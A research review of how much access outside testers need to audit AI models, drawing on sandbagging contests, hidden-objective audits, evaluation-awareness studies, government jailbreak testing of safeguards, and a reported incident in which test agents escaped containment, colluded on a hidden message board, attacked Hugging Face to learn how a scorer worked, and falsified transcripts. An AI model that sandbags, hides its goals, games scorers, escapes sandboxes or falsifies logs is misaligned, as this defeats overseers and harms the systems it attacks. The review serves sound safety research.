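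One solved example brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved honest models too. One honest model gained 10 points on hard science questions. At noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the computer opponent always played the same moves and a model could win by copying the example. A jump in the score therefore doesn't prove that a model was holding back. This is a problem mainly for testers who want to know whether a model was hiding its ability, rather than only what it can do.

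The probes gave mixed results. The blue team trained them to distinguish a model's activations when it played an honest character from those when it played a dishonest one. On Cedar, the probes gave clearly higher readings across many tests, which was the best evidence available in the first phase. The team didn't trust the probes enough to act on it, and had some reason for doubt. Double negatives and repeated answer options triggered the probes in both Oak and an honest model. On Oak, the final-layer probe fired in a pattern nobody could interpret, and later analysis found that it read no higher when the model was sandbagging than when it wasn't. Another honest model looked suspicious only because the team had calibrated its probe on too few ordinary conversations.

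The blue team also lacked information about the models. One of the honest models, Yew, was a copy of the small Llama padded with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected a model of Yew's size to do better and mistook its ordinary errors for deception. One sentence from the developer about how Yew was made would probably have cleared it, but the rules forbade the team from even trying to work out which model it came from.

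The contest had only five models and one blue team, so it can't give reliable detection rates. The second phase also gave the team more time and another look at the same models, so access alone doesn't explain the change from one correct answer to two. The winning conditions probably made the team's stated confidence more extreme, since the team had to give sandbagging models at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to win.

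### Looking for a flaw nobody has described

Testers in a sandbagging test know what kind of flaw to look for. Samuel Marks and colleagues gave testers less information in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue high ratings by exploiting flaws in its reward system, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then looked for the hidden objective using different tools. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams and one model, it is hard to separate the effect of access from the effect of the teams' skill.

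Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the search thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

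The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished every run with 10 guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its success rate with some of the added tools was:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
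| Writing the user's next message, with a second model writing varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated black-box auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools were all black-box, and they work by taking the model out of its usual role. A model that has learned not to admit a behaviour as an assistant may still reveal it when continuing a document or writing the user's half of a conversation. For example, when the agent had the target generate user messages, the model that favoured Anthropic staff wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent identified the behaviour from this clue in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.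 None of the white-box tools helped with that behaviour.

White-box tools helped on some models. When the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confession, the agent's success rate averaged 46.9% across the five white-box tools, compared with 40.2% for ordinary chat. On models with the stronger training against confession, the white-box tools made the agent slightly worse. One of the tools, a sparse autoencoder, splits a model's activations into features that people can label. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, it raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8, because it picked out several features about regulation. But the agent found the same bias in 15 runs when it used prefilling with varied prompts.

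Part of the problem was how the agent used what it saw. In a model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed directly relevant features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Steering meant to increase honesty led models to report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

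The table doesn't show that testers can manage without deeper access. The three winning tools are black-box in that they don't use the model's internals, but they need more than an ordinary chat window, which doesn't let a user continue raw text, write the model's opening words or generate the user's next message. A tester of a closed product would need the developer to allow these. The three tools also had an advantage over several of the white-box tools because a second model wrote tailored prompts for them, whereas the sparse autoencoder, for example, took its readings from 50 fixed, general prompts. Without the second model, the black-box tools gave no benefit either, so the results probably reflect automation as much as access. Haiku 4.5 was also a small model, and a more capable agent might make better use of noisy readings.

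*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), another comparison without an agent, had a similar result. It used models that keep a secret, such as a particular word. When testers asked about the secret directly, prefilling worked best. White-box tools also consistently improved on plain questioning, but by less. A model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret in its activations, which leaves the tools nothing to detect.

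Knowing what to look for can matter more than either kind of tool. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that the standard black-box techniques it tested never exposed a model's secret loyalty until the auditors knew who the model favoured. Even then, no technique succeeded in more than 17% of attempts.

None of AuditBench's white-box tools used fine-tuning, the form of access that did best in the experiments on suppressed knowledge. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that training a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples can reveal hidden behaviours, even when the tester doesn't know what triggers them. That would help an auditor who doesn't know where to start, but nobody has yet compared this technique with other auditing methods.

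### When the model recognises the test

Model organisms hide their flaws because researchers trained them to. Commercial models may do something similar without anyone intending it, because they sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it. This is called evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

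Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) that outside evaluators need white-box access because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Several recent models have speculated in their written reasoning that they were in a test, and evaluators can count these remarks if they can read the reasoning. But Apollo expects more capable models to get better at concealing that they recognise a test. It therefore wants evaluators to have access to the model's activations by default wherever they have grounds to suspect evaluation awareness or sandbagging, even if the model rarely mentions being tested.

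Some of its evidence comes from a joint project with OpenAI on the model o3. Deleting remarks about being tested from o3's reasoning raised the rate at which it took covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers altered the remarks directly, this is good evidence that o3's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour. However, it supports a narrower request than Apollo's, because editing a model's reasoning requires more access than an ordinary account provides, but not access to activations or weights.

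The main evidence for giving testers access to activations comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness inside the model using probes built from contrasting sets of prompts and a tool that translates activations into words. These methods found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put in writing. If those readings are right, an evaluator who saw only the written reasoning would have missed most cases.

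Anthropic also used activation steering on Mythos Preview and on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers usually find a steering direction by comparing a model's activations on two sets of prompts, such as prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like real use. Subtracting that direction while the model runs should make it act as if the situation were real. When Anthropic suppressed the representations linked to evaluation awareness, some forms of misaligned behaviour increased. An outside evaluator who could not steer the model would have missed this increase.

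That result calls for caution. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the direction researchers subtract may overlap with one that controls safe behaviour directly. Steering would then make the model behave worse even if its awareness of the test had no effect on its behaviour. Other researchers have shown that steering along directions for different traits can change how often jailbreaks succeed, because those directions overlap with the refusal direction.

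Labels on internal features can also mislead. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering the open model GPT-OSS-20b with features related to scheming raised its evaluation awareness. Steering with features related to sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they seem to want to hear, raised it by a similar amount. A tester who had tried only the scheming features might have concluded that scheming caused the awareness.

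Steering doesn't always uncover worse behaviour. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suppressed evaluation awareness in two models, and neither showed more self-preservation. In one of them, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, steering to increase awareness lowered measured self-preservation from 56.7% to 39.9%. That model's awareness was already low, at least by a count of keywords in its answers, so there may have been little to suppress. Still, the results suggest that evaluators can't assume every reassuring score is due to the model behaving better because it recognised the test.

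A sentence in the prompt can also work better than steering the model's activations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tracked a marker in one model's output that became more common when the prompt looked like a test. Adding a line to the system prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero, while steering reduced it less. Anyone who can write a system prompt can add that line, though it would presumably work less well on a model that had learned to disregard such assurances.

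Apollo also says that safety training is less effective at suppressing signals in the activations than signals in the text. That may be true of ordinary training, but Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained to evade white-box detectors learned to do so. In their own contest, something as harmless as a double negative could set off a probe. The 6.5% for Mythos Preview comes from tools of this general kind, and there was no planted answer to check it against.

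A more modest proposal in the same document is easier to defend. Apollo asks developers to give outside evaluators access equivalent to what the developers used in their own safety tests, unless they can show that it's unnecessary. If a developer reports that steering revealed only a small increase in bad behaviour, outsiders can't check the claim unless they can steer the model too. That holds even if steering proves to be a fairly crude method. Apollo tests models for the leading developers before release, so it has a professional interest in getting more access, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

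### Are planted flaws like real ones?

Experiments on model organisms may favour the wrong tools if planted flaws differ from those that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on a narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its internals. A flaw that grew gradually during training might be spread more widely, which would make white-box tools look better in these experiments than they are. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, for example, one model learned activation patterns so biased towards its secret word that the white-box tools became "unrealistically effective".

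Password-locked models may also make fine-tuning look more effective than it is. They underperform according to one simple rule, and a little training might break that rule more easily than it would change a model that reasons about what to hide. Taylor and colleagues warn that such a model might even perform well during training to avoid being changed, then go on sandbagging elsewhere, though their own models couldn't do this.

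Other features of these experiments put the black-box tools at a disadvantage. In Taylor and colleagues' contest, the red team could train its models to defeat the black-box methods it expected, but the rules forbade it from training against white-box detectors. This is partly why transcripts and prompts did poorly. This setup is a fair model of a dishonest developer who knows how outsiders will test, but it is probably too pessimistic about a model that picked up a bad habit by accident. Such a model might well mention the habit in its written reasoning, where a black-box tester with access to that reasoning would find it. AuditBench's models were also trained to resist prompts and prefills that asked for a confession, which makes the success of its black-box tools more impressive.

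The method used to plant a behaviour in a model can affect the result as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all its tools, AuditBench's agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Taylor and colleagues saw a similar effect in a practice round with simpler models. Using black-box methods, the blue team needed only 40 person-hours to catch one of two sandbagging models, moderately suspected the other and accused no honest model.

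This objection applies less to Che and colleagues' experiment than to the others. Developers use unlearning and refusal training on real models, and the jailbreak part of the study used models that other people had already released. The experiment provides the strongest support for deeper access, but only for finding out whether a suppressed ability is still there.

Researchers have also started to use models with secrets that no experimenter planted. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests prefilling and text completion on models that censor certain subjects, with questions such as how human rights groups have described the treatment of Falun Gong detainees. The testers can look up the answers elsewhere, so they still know what there is to find. But censorship, like a planted secret, is presumably deliberate, and a flaw that nobody chose could look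 quite different in the model's internals.

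## What have testers found with access to deployed safeguards and infrastructure?

Tests on real products avoid the main objection to planted flaws, but nobody knows how many flaws a real product has. Since 2025, a few outside teams have tested safeguards and internal systems at Anthropic and OpenAI with far more access than a customer gets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also attacked a copy of its own research platform. All of these teams found problems. A patient outsider without special access could have found some of them, but others were in systems that such a person could not reach.

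### Government tests at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2025, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of what is public about this work comes from Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). AISI confirms in a much shorter post, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, that both companies gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

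Both institutes tested successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers. AISI also tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf.

| | Anthropic's classifiers | OpenAI's biological safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | Prototypes, and models with anything from no protection to full protection | Prototypes, helpful-only models, and set-ups with chosen safeguards switched off |
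| Feedback on each attack | Classifier scores | The written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse |
| Information | Architecture, known vulnerabilities, detailed content rules | Safeguard design, internal policy on biological misuse |
| Account bans | Not stated | Switched off |
| Contact with staff | Daily at critical stages | Roughly weekly |
| Period | About a year | From May 2025 until at least August |

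Anthropic's testers found attacks that hide instructions in the input, several ways to disguise harmful text from the classifiers, and universal jailbreaks, each of which works on a wide range of harmful requests. They also built software that improves attacks automatically. Anthropic patched some of these flaws individually, but one universal jailbreak led it to redesign its safeguard architecture.

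The classifier scores probably saved the testers a lot of time. Suppose a classifier blocks anything that scores above 0.5, and rewording an attack lowers its score from 0.95 to 0.70. An outsider sees two identical refusals and may well give up on rewording, while a tester with the scores can see that it helped. An outsider who kept trying might still find an attack that works.

AISI's work at OpenAI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI fixed parts of the product, changed how it enforced its policies and trained its classifiers further. Some of the flaws were in the product's configuration and let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. An outsider might have found one of these by accident, but would not have learned which layer had failed.

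OpenAI says that real attackers would not have had these conditions. Switching off account bans may have mattered most. By the end of the most intensive period, finding a universal attack that got past the whole system took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI argues that these flags would probably have got an ordinary user banned. That is a fair point about an attacker using one account, but it is less reassuring about one who spreads the work over many accounts, or who gets a finished attack from someone else and so skips the attempts that raise the flags.

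CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 was closer to what an outsider could do. Early access helped the team learn how the system was built, but it then attacked the released product. The team found two new software vulnerabilities, which it first thought were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack on the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have given an attacker control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

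Anyone could use the released product, so a skilled outsider could probably have found the same flaws, though perhaps more slowly. OpenAI attributes the success to the team's combined expertise in cybersecurity and AI.

Anthropic draws a stronger conclusion from its own tests, that deeper access lets testers find more sophisticated vulnerabilities. That is plausible, but the company doesn't report what the same people found or missed without the extra access. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, makes a different claim, that the tests led to concrete security improvements.

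### A staging copy of a research platform

AISI has also tested the platform its own researchers work on. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AI models did much of the attacking. The target was a separate staging copy of the platform, with the same defences but no real data. AISI assumed that the attacker already had a researcher's access and could run commands on a developer's virtual machine. From there, the attacker would try to gain extra permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

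In one approach, a coding agent read the platform's private source code and reported possible weaknesses. This produced the most findings labelled "high" or "critical", but an engineer who knew the code found that many were less serious than the agent's ratings indicated or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate design choices, and some others were already handled elsewhere in the code. This method was the easiest to start but needed the most human work, because sorting through the reports took so much of the most experienced engineers' time.

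AISI also let models attack the running copy, sometimes as autonomous agents and sometimes with a security researcher approving each action. Both approaches found a misconfiguration that allowed an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the whole route for less than £150 in computing costs.

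Because AISI owned the platform, it could also see how the platform's defences responded, which an outside attacker could not have done. A basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the autonomous agents' activity, but a more advanced monitoring system correctly identified some of the aggressive behaviour as unusual.

AISI's agents started from a position that a dishonest employee or a thief with a researcher's password could reach, but a person with no account could not. The exercise suggests that a description of a system is a poor substitute for the system itself, because agents in the running copy could try an attack to see whether it worked. But the approaches also differed in how much human effort went into them, so this isn't a clean comparison of two kinds of access. AISI was also testing a research platform, and its defences may not resemble those of a commercial AI product.

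### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to autonomous AI agents working from many short-lived computing environments. From more than 17,000 recorded events, the company could reconstruct a timeline and list the credentials the intruder had touched. It could not tell which model was behind the agents, or whether it was a jailbroken commercial model or an open one without restrictions.

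The two companies identified the source by comparing records. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring alert on 19 July led the company to investigate its own agents. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and had escaped the environment meant to contain them.

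OpenAI then invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to investigate jointly. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 of free computing credits to analyse the data. They could not question the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask the company for data.

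These records showed that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, were communicating on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face could see many actions from many machines, but it could not see agents recruiting each other and assigning tasks, because those messages were on a server inside OpenAI. OpenAI had already revealed the message boards at a security conference in early August. The inquiry added independent counts and a detailed account of what the agents were trying to do.

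With inside access, Wijk and colleagues also reached a different conclusion about the agents' motive: they were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked. Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass the test. That was a reasonable inference, since the agents had downloaded private files from a similar test.

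Their explanation depends on what the agents already knew. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret string as proof that its attack had worked. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had found a way to generate this string without completing the task. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the string improperly. Many had decided, often correctly, that their tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the intended method cannot work on roughly 30–40% of the targets. These agents would have had little use for an answer key, but information about the scorer might have helped them fool it.

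OpenAI had not switched on any check of the transcripts, which nobody outside the company could have known. The agents could have passed by submitting the string, without attacking Hugging Face.

The motive is less certain than the scale. The figure of 1,200 comes from a simple text search for agents that used the main message board, but working out why they acted required interpreting extremely long transcripts. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents, for most of this reading. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The attacking agents had also falsified parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, although the cases the researchers found were small and obvious. OpenAI's report, published the same day, still says that agents thought Hugging Face might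 host solutions to their tasks. Each explanation may be true of some agents.

The inquiry also shows how additional records can correct a mistake. For their first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI provided 1,196, selected by searching for use of the main message board. During that visit, the researchers learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. They also had two more days, so the extra transcripts may not be the only reason they found the mistake.

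OpenAI's staff had much deeper access than these researchers but still missed the significance of earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI admits that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. The outside researchers did not assess this, because the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation. They also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR had previously said that an inquiry covering such root causes could take weeks or months.

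Since 2025, outside testers have begun to examine this sort of internal monitoring directly. METR (2026) reported in March that one of its staff had spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's agent monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR judged that none of them severely undermined the main claims of the company's risk report. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour and had also found several new vulnerabilities. Customers don't interact with these systems, so an outsider with an ordinary account could not have tested them.

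### How much did the access matter?

Testers with privileged access found problems in these cases, but none included an equally skilled team with the same amount of time and only outside access. The cases therefore don't show how many of those problems the same testers would have found without privileged access.

The 2025 safeguard tests leave a serious gap in the evidence because they don't show how much access to classifier scores and internal documents helped. The government testers were specialists who had months to work and could talk to the developers' engineers. They also attacked prototypes, which presumably had more flaws than the finished products. Any of these advantages could have helped them produce a dozen vulnerability reports, even if the scores and documents contributed very little.

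The companies may already have some of the data needed for a rough comparison. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing across three safeguard campaigns, and Anthropic runs public bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic says the bounties produce many varied reports, while expert teams can find subtler attacks. Neither company says how many of the government testers' findings also turned up in its other tests. That number would be worth publishing, even though the groups differed in skill and time.

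The missing comparison matters much less for the Hugging Face intrusion. No outsider, however skilled, could have read messages on a private server, so access accounts for almost everything the inquiry learned from those messages. The same is true of the tests of internal monitoring. For those tests, it would be more useful to compare METR's testers with the developer's own security staff, who already have access, and see whether the testers found anything the staff would have missed.

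We also can't infer how often deep access helps from a handful of published successes. A company has little reason to write about a privileged test that found nothing, and it usually decides how much to publish about one that found something. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to release so much detail about the Hugging Face attack.

### A trial that would measure the difference

A fair trial would randomly assign different levels of access to teams testing the same version of a product. The organisers might recruit 32 teams of two, give them the same qualifying exercise and pair teams with similar scores. A coin toss would decide which team in each pair got an ordinary account and which got classifier scores, safeguard documents, a helpful-only model and protection from account bans. All the teams would have two weeks and the same computing budget. Time spent learning to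 use the extra tools would count towards the two weeks, since testers outside the trial have to spend that time too.

Reviewers who didn't know which team had sent each report would confirm the flaws, remove duplicates and rate their severity. Someone with an ordinary account would then try each confirmed attack on the product customers use, because a team with privileged access could otherwise score well by finding weaknesses that appear only when a safeguard is off. The developer could also plant a few flaws in the test version, which would reveal some of what every team missed. The organisers should report planted flaws separately from natural ones.

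The number of teams depends on how much their results vary. Suppose teams with ordinary accounts find four flaws on average and privileged teams find six, with a standard deviation of two flaws within each group. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of teams needed in each group is roughly:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² = 2 × 7.84 × (2 ÷ 2)² ≈ 16

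That makes 32 teams. If each person works 80 hours, the trial takes 5,120 hours of testing, about as many as OpenAI says its three safeguard campaigns took. Comparing matched pairs should make the result somewhat more precise. But if privileged access adds only one flaw per team, the trial would need about four times as many teams.

Two teams with identical access will find different flaws, so if a privileged team reports five flaws that an outside team missed, a second outside team might have found some of them too. The organisers should therefore compare the overlap between two outside teams' findings with the overlap between an outside team's findings and a privileged team's. If the overlaps are similar, the extra access probably isn't leading testers to different kinds of flaws, although it may still help them find more.

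This trial would not show which part of the access helped. The organisers could instead randomly assign three privileges independently, such as classifier scores, safeguard documents and protection from bans. Half the teams would get each privilege, so every comparison would still be between 16 teams with it and 16 without. But only four teams would have all three privileges and four would have none, too few to reliably compare full access with an ordinary account. A developer deciding which tools to build for testers would probably prefer this version, while a regulator deciding whether to require deep access at all would learn more from the simpler trial.

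AI agents would make a trial on infrastructure much cheaper. AISI's five-step attack cost less than £150 to find, so 200 runs at that price would cost less than £30,000. The organisers could start the same agent with no account, with a researcher's account, or with a researcher's account and the source code, and repeat each condition many times on identical staging copies. This would remove differences in skill between the groups, though the results might not apply to human testers. After the events of July 2026, the organisers would also need very good containment.

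Incident investigations are poorly suited to random assignment, but there is a simpler way to test what access adds. Before investigators enter the company, a separate team could answer the same questions using only public statements and whatever logs the victim is willing to share. If the team submitted its answers before the investigators reported, anyone could compare the two and see what the internal records had changed. In July 2026, that team would probably have concluded that a swarm of AI agents carried out the attack to steal test answers.

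## What levels of access have been defined?

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on separate terms with the government testers who attacked their safeguards, and described those terms differently. Comparing two such tests means working through long lists of permissions, and a regulator that wants deep access has to write its own list. Several groups have therefore proposed standard definitions. One scale ranks the access itself, while another ranks how much confidence an audit can give and derives the access from that. European law and an industry standard tie access to the purpose of the test rather than defining levels.

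### Three levels for tests of dangerous capabilities

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues published the scale that ranks access directly. They designed it for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. To reach a level, a developer must also grant everything in the levels below it.

In the table, the system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model, and a sampling method is the rule for picking each token. Dual-use topics are subjects with both harmless and harmful applications, such as virology.

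| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Prompting, versions saved during training, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, classifiers the tester can switch off | Fine-tuning on any data, choice of sampling method, token probabilities, classifier responses | Full access to activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, direct testing of classifiers |
| Training data | Excluded topics, dual-use topics, subjects of safety training | Nothing | Detailed breakdown of the datasets and of how the developer curated them |
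| Deployment | System prompt, and the model's tools and permissions | Configuration of connected tools and data, sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Developer's own tests | Assertions about the results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards, design of filters and monitors, performance figures | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules on employees' access |
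| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues wanted companies, evaluators and policymakers to have a common vocabulary, and they expect to revise the levels as practice changes. They worked from public information about the access companies had granted, so some private arrangements may already give deeper access than they assumed.

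The short names of the levels are less exact than the table. AL1 stands for "black-box model access and minimal information", AL2 for grey-box access and substantial information, and AL3 for white-box access and comprehensive information. Elsewhere in the paper, Charnock and colleagues sort each kind of information into minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. They class the filters' design and performance figures as substantial, yet AL1 includes both. AL2 also adds nothing about training data, so a developer could truthfully claim AL2, with its "substantial information", after telling the evaluator no more about that data than AL1 requires.

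Charnock and colleagues define no level for a tester who can read activations but can't calculate gradients. Such a tester has more access than AL2 gives and less than AL3. Their general description of grey-box access includes viewing some activations, but their list for AL2 doesn't, and activations first appear at AL3 as part of full access. This gap is awkward because a tester needs to read activations to run a probe on a model suspected of sandbagging.

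### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it treats as posing systemic risk. Roughly, that means a risk of serious harm that comes from a model's most powerful capabilities and can spread widely. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out one way to meet those duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who chaired the working groups behind the chapter, describe the Code as voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with the Act by other means.

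A company that signs the Code agrees to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues wrote their scale partly because the Code doesn't spell out what that means in practice. They rely on four provisions, which they describe as follows:

- Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after a model's release. Signatories must give external evaluators the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, along with their chains of thought.
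- Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, including the risk that a test misses an ability because the model is sandbagging.
- Appendix 3.3 requires an assessment of how well the safeguards work, including under attack.
- Appendix 3.4 covers resources. Evaluation teams must get the specification of the model's intended behaviour, the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate for the risk and the method. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

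These provisions are about six months older than the scale and contain no numbered levels. Charnock and colleagues connect the two through the Code's definition of "appropriate", which can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Best practice is what developers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk. The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology, and more innovative methods go beyond that. Charnock and colleagues believe AL1 corresponds to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods. They acknowledge that others may read the Code differently, and that following best practice or the state of the art isn't necessarily enough to comply.

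Measure 3.5 deals with models already on the market, but Charnock and colleagues use it to argue that evaluators should probably also get helpful-only versions and chains of thought before release, because the security risks and costs are likely to be similar. That is plausible, since a company that has to build such an interface anyway can build it a little earlier. A developer could still object that an unreleased model is more commercially sensitive than one on sale, and Measure 3.5 alone wouldn't settle the dispute.

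The 20 business days are also less firm than they look in the table. Charnock and colleagues sometimes call them a requirement, but Appendix 3.4, as they describe it, covers only most cases. A company could argue that its model or test was an exception.

Charnock and colleagues base their case for AL2 on precedent. Developers have at various times let outsiders fine-tune on their own data, change sampling settings and see token probabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave government testers details of their safeguards, and Anthropic gave them classifier scores. The paper doesn't name any evaluator that had all of this at once, so AL2 combines the best terms on record rather than describing an arrangement somebody has tried. Charnock and colleagues still think AL2 is clearly feasible for developers, because interfaces, secure computing environments and confidentiality agreements can deal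 with most of the remaining risk.

AL3 counted as "more innovative" in January because, as far as Charnock and colleagues knew, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. That label could go out of date quickly. By May, Apollo Research (2026) was arguing that external evaluators need white-box access to guarantee state-of-the-art assurance. If the Commission came to agree, AL3's model access would move from "more innovative" to "the state of the art" without any change to AL3 itself. This is a good reason for a company and an evaluator to list the permissions themselves in a contract, such as access to gradients and activations, because the meaning of "state-of-the-art access" will change during a long engagement.

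### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had its own power, independent of the Code, to evaluate general-purpose models under Article 92 of the AI Act. The text, on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* page, gives two grounds for an evaluation. The Commission can check whether a developer is meeting its obligations when the information it has already requested is insufficient, and it can investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It may request access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it must state its reasons, the deadline and the fines for failing to provide access.

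Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. It can set minimum connection speeds, and the developer must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation.

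On paper, this goes further than AL3, Charnock and colleagues' top level, which includes full use of activations and gradients but doesn't mention hosting infrastructure or parity with employees. However, the regulation lists what the Commission may request, and the request must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so a developer could argue that a particular evaluation doesn't need the weights. Only the Commission and the independent experts it appoints can use this power. An outside evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research can't use it to get access on its own behalf.

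The regulation doesn't set a length for evaluations. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) criticised the March draft for leaving this to the Commission's discretion and recommended periods that reflect a model's complexity and risk. The final text requires a time limit, but only for the developer to provide access. Article 2 doesn't guarantee the Commission's experts 20 business days, or any other minimum period, once they have access.

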